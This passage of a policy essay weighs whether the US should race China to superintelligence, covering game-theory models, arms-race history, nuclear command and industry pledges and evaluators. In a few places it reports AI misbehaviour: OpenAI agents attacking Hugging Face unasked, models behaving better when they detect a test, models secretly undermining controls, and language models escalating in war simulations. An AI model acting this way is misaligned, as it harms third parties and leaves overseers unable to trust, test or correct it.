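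He cites Stanford's AI Index as evidence against a lasting lead. In the Index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 9 percent to 2 percent in the 13 months to February 2025. The figures come from a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Scores are around 1,300 points, so a 9 percent gap means the American model would win about 66 percent of votes, and a 2 percent gap means it would win about 54 percent. That is a large change, but people who vote on short conversations may not notice differences that matter in harder work.

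A small gap between competitors can be used to argue for or against racing. Abiri concludes that a lead of a few months isn't worth a permanent loss of safety. A supporter of the race would answer that with a gap that small, a few months of delay would be enough to lose the lead. Abiri's conclusion depends on whether anyone could win the race decisively in those months.

Abiri's evidence that rules don't slow innovation is weaker. Companies report that well-designed rules make their work easier, and clear rules can reduce uncertainty about who is liable for harm. But much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, where one review found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small. A carmaker that has to reduce exhaust fumes may discover a better engine, but it is less clear that an AI developer waiting for an outside test would discover anything that made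 up for the delay. On security, Abiri argues that deregulation makes disinformation, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more likely. That seems right for rules that prevent those harms, but it doesn't justify every rule that companies oppose.

He finds a milder version of the same policy in China. In July 2023 Beijing dropped a proposal to license every generative AI service in advance, and Reuters judged the final rules "far less onerous" than the draft. But China kept security assessments, algorithm filings and strict content controls. American companies faced no comparable national rules, so if China was giving up regulation to win a race, it gave up less than the United States did.

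According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, the industry has used the race narrative to seek public support as well as to oppose regulation. It first cited competition with China to oppose a federal privacy law, a set of antitrust bills in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. It later used the same argument to ask for subsidies, investment and trade measures, which the institute calls "AI arms race 2.0". OpenAI argued that national security required letting developers train AI on copyrighted work. Governments elsewhere joined in, with the European Commission announcing a €20 billion fund for AI and France announcing about €110 billion in investment pledges.

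This helps explain how the contest between companies became part of the contest between states. A subsidy meant to help the United States beat China also helps the companies that receive it compete with each other. But the race narrative doesn't always benefit the industry. The AI Now Institute points out that the limits Washington put on chip exports to help win the race angered Nvidia and Oracle, which lost customers.

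### An order that Trump didn't sign

In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos and cybersecurity. The White House then prepared an executive order that, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026), contained a voluntary framework for companies to share new models with the government before releasing them.

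Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he called it off a few hours before the ceremony. He told journalists that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

Trump's appeal to the lead over China is as direct a use of the race against oversight as the public record is likely to contain, but it doesn't prove that China was why he postponed the order. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites unnamed people who said that several chief executives couldn't attend, and reports that the cause of the delay wasn't entirely clear. PYMNTS relays reports that prominent technology leaders had questioned parts of the order. If they changed Trump's mind, he may have cited China because that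 was easier to defend in public than a request from the companies the order covered.

The framework Trump declined to sign would probably have done little to reduce America's lead, because companies could have ignored it. Serena Booth, a computer scientist who has advised a Senate committee, told Binkley and O'Brien that testing the most capable models before release was reasonable, but that a slow review could hold back innovation. She was describing a stricter system than this framework.

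The race argument doesn't always win. Within weeks of the cancelled ceremony, the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5, which interrupted a leading American product much more than a voluntary review would have. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters said America needed the ban to avoid losing to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. California also passed a safety law the year after its governor vetoed SB 1047.

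### The case that China is racing

Some official American documents treat the race as fact. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, also advised the head of Palantir. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted by Lawfare, opens by stating that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan calls for removing regulatory barriers, speeding up data-centre construction and discouraging state AI laws. These documents are good evidence of what American officials believed or wanted others to believe, but China's own plans, budgets and models are better evidence about China.

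Chinese leaders and scientists themselves use competitive language about AI. China's 2017 plan set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. China's leader, Xi Jinping, called in 2018 for the country to occupy "the high ground" in critical AI technologies, and in April 2025 he urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the state newspaper People's Daily that AI was a strategic height over which the major powers were competing.

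*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a broad Chinese national effort that combines state-backed industrial policy with strong companies and a large scientific workforce. In 2024 the Chinese state and its banks put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into a third national semiconductor fund. In 2025 a national AI fund was added with 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. These figures exclude help from local governments. But the semiconductor fund is meant to last 15 years, while the four big American builders of data centres planned to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone.

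China's models are the most convincing evidence that it is a serious competitor. Many of the strongest open-weight models, which Epoch AI puts about four months behind the best closed ones, are Chinese. *The Great AI Game*, published by the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, also finds that open models repeatedly catch up within months, but warns that this may not last if leading companies get better at protecting their models. A country can follow closely without racing, since copying is cheaper than leading. An American planner may not care which China is doing, because a follower four months behind could take the lead if the leader stopped. But a follower that relies on copying would also slow down if it had nothing new to copy.

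### What Beijing is pursuing

China's main plan for using AI, the AI+ Initiative of 2025, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through industry and public services, with the economy and an ageing population as urgent concerns. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 does mention AGI, but commits the country only to "explore development paths" for it. The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so it is risky to treat mentions of AGI in translated documents as evidence of a race to superintelligence.

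Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Liu that the Communist Party asks what the technology can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. China's top planning agency has compared AI to steam engines and electricity. Liu also reports that the government has made no concerted attempt to centralize control of the country's compute, which a state project to build AGI would need.

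Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also note that neither the United States nor China has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the first nuclear weapons. They conclude that China isn't obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". That qualification matters because outsiders can't see the Chinese Communist Party's internal discussions, and a government that had decided to race might prefer not to announce it.

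The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive named superintelligence as the eventual goal. Their budgets are much smaller than their American rivals'. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that enlarging language models will produce AGI, and think AGI will need a body to learn about the physical world.

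China's spreading of cheap AI through its factories doesn't clearly show its intentions, because it has fewer advanced chips than the United States. A country that wanted to race but lacked the compute would do the same thing as one that didn't want to race. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the United States would have a decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and AGI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, similarly says that spreading AI through industry suits China's strengths. The case that China isn't racing would be much stronger if it obtained many more advanced chips and still didn't concentrate them on AGI.

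China may instead be competing hard for customers, data and influence in third countries. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng urges Beijing to win them with open models and low prices. Di is a scholar, not a government spokesman, but his advice resembles Sacks's aim of having the world run on American technology. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that the two states are competing over markets, chips and technical standards. There is much less support for the claim that would best justify taking large risks to finish first, that Beijing is running a crash programme for superintelligence.

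### Can talk of a race start one?

Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the language of a race could be dangerous even if no race existed. It could persuade governments that they had no time for caution and make cooperation look naive, and so bring about the race it described. Ó hÉigeartaigh developed this argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), where he concluded that actors linked to the United States were almost entirely responsible for constructing and promoting the claim that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, he and Heeks trace the related talk of a cold war largely to "securitisation", in which officials and commentators recast a technology as a matter of national security.

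The two games from Abraham and colleagues show when words could have this effect. In the coordination game, a government should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Suppose it is 80 percent sure, and a year of speeches about an inevitable race lowers that to 50 percent. Its best choice is now to race, even though the technology and the rival's plans haven't changed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the speeches make no difference because racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. Language therefore matters most when governments think racing is so dangerous that each would hold back if it expected the other to.

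Direct evidence of this effect is scarce. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant told her that the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared this effect, but this is one person's account. Showing that American language changed Chinese policy would require records of Chinese officials citing it when they chose speed over caution.

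Hostile language doesn't always prevent cooperation. In spring 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international rules, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

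The narrative of a race with China also can't explain why American companies race each other. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before a Google conference, and Anthropic would still have to pay for the compute it has contracted for if politicians stopped talking about China. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh likewise says that American companies are racing to AGI but denies that China is.

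## Should a country try to win? Arguments from strategy and past arms races

Even if China isn't racing to superintelligence now, it could start later, and losing to it might be worse than racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for trying to win in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). Reduced to its premises, the argument is:

1. Superintelligence will give its first owner decisive power over other states.
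2. A hostile rival will build it even if the United States holds back.
3. A country with a long lead can slow down when safety requires it, but a country in a close race can't.
4. Therefore, the United States should try to arrive first, and by a wide margin.

Aschenbrenner's example of decisive power is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. He thinks China could compete by building power stations faster than America and stealing American algorithms. He considers a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could break it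 and win before the other caught up.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, makes a different case for speed in the collection from Perry World House and RAND. She thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI, when states know it is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are and so assume the worst. Faster development would shorten that period. AGI could then help governments avoid wars by predicting how a rival would interpret a blockade or a new sanction.

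Kreps assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published tests and estimates of compute. Her argument therefore supports fast, visible development rather than a secret national project to beat China. It also depends on AGI being far away. She expects it in 15 to 30 years, so hurrying could remove a decade of uncertainty. Miles Brundage, who argues against unrestrained competition in the same collection, expected AI to do almost all valuable computer work by the end of 2027. If he is roughly right, hurrying would remove little uncertainty and use up the time left for safety work. Kreps's historical example also fits her argument poorly, because the crises she blames on uncertainty, over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, all came after the atomic bomb had arrived.

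### Would the winner gain decisive power?

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that AI would undo nuclear deterrence. Nuclear weapons let a weak state destroy a strong state's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it. Fearon argues that AI would change this only if it enabled either a strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or a nearly perfect defence against them.

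A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same time, without a realistic rehearsal. If a rival has 100 weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is only 37 percent. The rival could lower that chance further by using decoys or hiding weapons in new places.

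Aschenbrenner's own evidence for better missile defence shows how hard the other route is. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, in which Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 percent. If a defence stopped the same share of 300 nuclear warheads, three would still get through. A state that no longer trusted its missiles could also smuggle bombs into enemy cities or send them by sea. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

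Supporters of racing can reply that superintelligence would find methods nobody has thought of. Fearon answers that if AI could do anything physically possible, racing would still make no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. Fearon's argument is strong against AI that improves known weapons, but it can't rule out something entirely new. He also accepts that AI could help a state seize territory its opponent values less than its own survival, and mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan. So a nuclear power that came second in the race might lose a good deal without being in danger of conquest.

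Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that power may depend on the size of the lead. If AI advances in many small steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. A long lead is hard to keep when rivals can steal models. They put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can stop a determined attack by a leading state. Aschenbrenner also expects theft and concludes that companies must lock down their laboratories. But until they do, faster American progress would also speed up China's.

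### The racer could lose, start a war or lose control

The case for racing assumes that the country that races will probably win. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one side can win, and that it might not be the United States. According to Aschenbrenner, China added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. If the race depended mainly on building power stations, the United States could lose a race it had provoked.

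The leading country could also be attacked before it finished. A government that believed its rival was months away from overwhelming power might bomb the rival's data centres while it still could. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither China nor the United States is likely to attack a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a race would add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

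If Fearon is right, a preventive war makes less sense, because a country has no need to attack a rival that can't gain decisive power. But leaders act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, warns that fear of a disarming strike could lead to an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. American officials and executives who promise that AI will bring lasting dominance may therefore make war more likely even if they are wrong about the technology.

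The third danger is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the system they have built. The AI would then hold the power, not the country that won. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and, increasingly, to help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true. But if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. A country could offset this by doubling its safety research, but money can't speed up legislation or negotiations between governments in the same way.

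### Can a country spend its lead on safety?

Aschenbrenner suggests that a leading country could "cash in" part of its lead, for example by delaying for six months during the most dangerous stage. Similarly, in Armstrong's model, a leader that is far enough ahead can be completely safe without losing its lead. But the lead has to be longer than the delay. If China is about four months behind, as the best open-weight models are, a six-month delay would leave America two months behind. America could keep its lead with shorter delays, such as OpenAI's pauses in 2026.

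The premises are also in tension. If a lead of a few months gives decisive power, as Aschenbrenner thinks it might, every month spent on safety gives up part of the advantage the country raced to gain. If a few months matter little, the country can spend them on safety but has less reason to race. A government would have to care enough about safety to accept the loss, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does.

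### If the rival might race anyway

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how their objections change the game. The first column of numbers shows one country's payoffs as supporters of racing see them. The next column accounts for the dangers of a race, and the last also accounts for doubts about decisive power.

| What happens | Supporters' view | With the dangers of a race | With doubts about decisive power |
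|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The supporters see this as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the game in the last column is no longer one, because a country gains nothing by racing if its rival doesn't. But it also loses nothing, and if its rival does race, it does better by racing too. A country with any doubt about whether its rival will hold back would therefore still race, unless its own choice affected its rival's.

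Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it does, because one country's racing convinces the other that it has to race too. Suppose China would certainly race if the United States did. With the numbers in the last column, the United States expects 1 from racing. If it holds back, it expects 3 multiplied by the chance that China also holds back. Restraint is better if the chance that China would race anyway is less than two-thirds. The researchers warn against reading much into their exact numbers, but the case for restraint depends on how much it would influence China. The lack of evidence for a Chinese crash programme makes restraint more attractive now, though good evidence of one would weaken the case.

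The case for restraint is much stronger if a race could end in human extinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction might be worse than a rival's victory. If so, the payoff when both countries race would fall below 0, and a country would do better to hold back even if it knew its rival was racing.

### The contest between armed forces

Armed forces compete for AI whether or not their governments want AGI. For 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly aerial drones. This category is much broader than its earlier requests for AI, so the amount can't be compared directly with them. China doesn't publish an equivalent figure, but in 2021 researchers at Georgetown University estimated that China's military spent between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion a year on AI, about as much as the American military did.

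The Pentagon has used AI to analyse intelligence and plan operations in Iran, according to War on the Rocks. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so developers have added software that guides the drone over the last stretch without the pilot. An army that insists on continuous human control loses more drones to jamming, which creates pressure to automate. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this doesn't mean a person has to approve every strike.

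Brundage warns that automated forces could start a "flash war". He takes the name from the flash crash of May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and American share prices plunged, then largely recovered within about half an hour. The exchanges later cancelled many of the trades, which would be impossible with missile strikes. AI advisers might also make escalation more likely. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, five language models ran imaginary countries in simulated crises, and all five showed some tendency to escalate. Those models are now old, and a simulation may not show how an army would use AI, but the results give armed forces a reason to test their systems for this tendency.

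### Human control of nuclear weapons

The pressure to decide quickly is greatest in nuclear command. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a nearby submarine takes much less. AI could give leaders more time to decide by combining radar and satellite reports faster. It could also leave them less time if it helped an enemy attack faster or disrupt communications.

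A state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might want a system that could retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built one, known as the "dead hand", although most accounts say that officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision. Rendall and colleagues think full automation might appeal to weaker nuclear states that are losing ground. Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their nuclear arsenals.

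In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls this agreement "low-hanging fruit", since few leaders would want to hand the decision to a machine. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*.

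The promises are also vague. States still don't agree on what "human control" means, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* says a human in the loop is necessary but "woefully insufficient".

A false alarm in 1983 shows why. Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. He had some idea of how the system could fail and a reason to doubt it. A president who saw only an AI's summary, with a few minutes to respond, would still make the final decision but might have no basis for doubting the summary. A promise about who orders a launch doesn't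 cover the software that person relies on to judge whether an attack is under way.

### The atomic bomb project after Germany fell behind

The American atomic bomb project shows how a race can continue after the rival has dropped out. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that it might lead to a bomb. American and British scientists, many of them refugees from the Nazis, feared that Germany would build one first. In 1942 the German authorities concluded that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and kept their research small. The Americans didn't know this, and that same year they turned their research into a vast industrial programme, the Manhattan Project.

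In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. The United States continued its own project. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944 because the German threat had gone. He is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. He later wrote that colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, hoped it would end the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He also recalled General Leslie Groves, the project's director, saying in 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. By the end of the war, the project had cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people.

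Starting the Manhattan Project was reasonable given what the Allies knew in 1942. But by the time the original reason for it disappeared, the people involved had found other reasons to continue, and nobody was responsible for deciding whether to stop. AI companies could face the same problem. If the US government learned that China had no plan to build superintelligence, American companies would still have customers and domestic rivals as reasons to continue.

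Aschenbrenner draws a more favourable lesson from the years after the war, arguing that the United States used its nuclear lead to establish international rules against the spread of nuclear weapons and should do the same with AI. But the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control in 1946. It blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had the bomb, and tested its own in 1949 with help from spies. Although American power mattered, the Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, after five countries had tested nuclear weapons.

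### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, the United States raced against a Soviet missile force that barely existed. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, which showed that it could build powerful rockets. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign. By September 1961, photographs from new spy satellites had led the agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number may have been as low as four, fewer than the United States already had.

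The analysts had estimated what Soviet factories could produce, which was much more than the Soviet Union had chosen to build. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, missile manufacturers and opposition politicians benefited from high estimates. Aschenbrenner's advice to assume an all-out Chinese effort risks the same mistake of confusing what a rival could do with what it will do.

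By late 1961, American intelligence estimates no longer showed a Soviet lead in missiles, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union was by then behind when Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to catch up. American fear of a Soviet lead that didn't exist had contributed to the Cuban missile crisis, one of the most dangerous of the Cold War.

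Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival. In 1949, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. American officials could overestimate or underestimate China in the same way. Better information corrected the missile estimates, which supports Kreps's case for letting rivals see each other's progress but not her case for speed.

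### Do arms races cause wars?

In 1979, the political scientist Michael Wallace studied 99 serious disputes involving major powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 led to war. Of the other 71, only three did. Critics objected that he had counted the world wars many times, once for each pair of countries that fought. Paul Diehl used different methods in 1983 and found that only a quarter of disputes after a mutual military build-up led to war, and that about three-quarters of wars began without such a build-up. In 2005, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison compared long-standing rivals and found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely.

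Most of this research suggests some connection between arms races and war, but it is hard to tell which causes which. Countries that expect a war have good reason to arm, so an arms race may be a sign of coming war rather than its cause. Building weapons can also deter an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for four decades without fighting each other directly, though the Cuban missile crisis suggests that this was partly luck.

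These studies are also a poor guide to AI, because they cover military build-ups and most spending on AI is commercial. Missiles earned governments no income, whereas AI companies would keep building for profit even if the two states made peace. Spy satellites could count missile launchers, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its computers are doing or how capable its models are. Nuclear warheads have no goals, so past arms races offer no evidence about losing control of AI.

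The leader in an AI race could also lose its advantage through theft much faster than the United States lost its nuclear monopoly. Soviet spies sent home detailed plans of the American bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to build reactors, produce plutonium and test a weapon. A country that stole an advanced AI model could start using it as soon as it had enough chips to run it.

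## Company pledges, audits and laws

Even a country that won't slow down for its rivals can change how its own companies race. Companies can make promises, governments can pass laws and courts can award damages. Any of these can make developers take more care, such as by testing for longer, or reduce the reward for speed, such as by limiting how fast anyone may advance. Almost all the measures in place by December 2026 are meant only to make developers take more care. In most of the formal models, developers that still gain by arriving first would keep racing under such measures, though perhaps less dangerously.

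### From a staff letter to a three-step plan

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It asked Washington to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI research, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter soon had 1,224 signatures and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

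The letter is nonbinding and calls for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, so people can support it even if they disagree about when to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement among developers that progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already asked for stricter laws in June. He wanted compulsory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares the slowness of legislatures to that of Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

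By September, Amodei thought testing was not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet by hijacking computers. This is one executive's forecast, but he made it about his own industry shortly before selling shares in his company.

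His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes it easier to check how careful a company is but doesn't change the reward for speed. The second step would, but Amodei concedes that parts of it are "legally challenging" without government support.

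Sam Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also supported Amodei but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities could make restraint harder, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longer a company can keep its progress private, the larger the lead it can gain by cheating.

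In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Only the last two would reduce what a developer gains by hurrying. They would also restrict using AI to build better AI, which Anthropic's prospectus describes as the core of its business plan. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic would give up this advantage only when its rivals had to give it up too. But in that case, Anthropic gives up little by supporting a speed limit before a government enacts one.

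### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this misses a lot. A model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it, as OpenAI's did in July. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also behave better when it detects a test. Apollo sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face breach fits its argument well.

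Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed up evaluators by mid-November. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

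| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from its models | Employee-like access |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Safety practices | Anthropic pays for the work |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly undermine the controls on them | Six people for four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in a large training run | Two separate assessments |
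| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describe the terms of OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators. Depending on the assessment, OpenAI gives evaluators unfinished models, source code, training data and records from its monitoring systems, which is much more than outsiders usually saw before. Goodfire will publish findings as well as report to OpenAI, and Apollo may tell the public what it was not allowed to examine.

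OpenAI's programme is still less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If Apollo is approached by an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, it has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but thinks OpenAI is retreating from Altman's pledge. He accepts that the programme may satisfy the weaker promise in the White House Accord.

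Restrictions on conversations between employees and evaluators matter because an evaluator may not know which records to ask for until an employee mentions a problem. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account. The dismissals give the remaining staff a reason to say less, regardless of whose account is right.

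Anthropic's arrangement has a different weakness, which is that the company pays Accenture despite saying that evaluators should not depend financially on the developer they examine. The two already ran a business group together, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should inspect a developer while doing other significant business with it. Companies in most industries pay their own financial auditors, but the law can punish negligent auditors, and other rules limit what else they may sell to their clients. METR avoids the conflict by refusing payment, although the supply of large donations limits how many such organisations can exist.

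A Transluce team that stays for six weeks will leave before the typical leading model loses its lead in Epoch AI's index. More importantly, the agreements let evaluators learn and publish but don't give them the power to stop a training run or a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the work may achieve little if its findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. Embedded evaluators could still make a future speed limit easier to enforce, because they could see whether a company was obeying it.

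### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and describes four layers of control, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*:

- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use, and ensures that they don't break into other systems.
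- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the Accord. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

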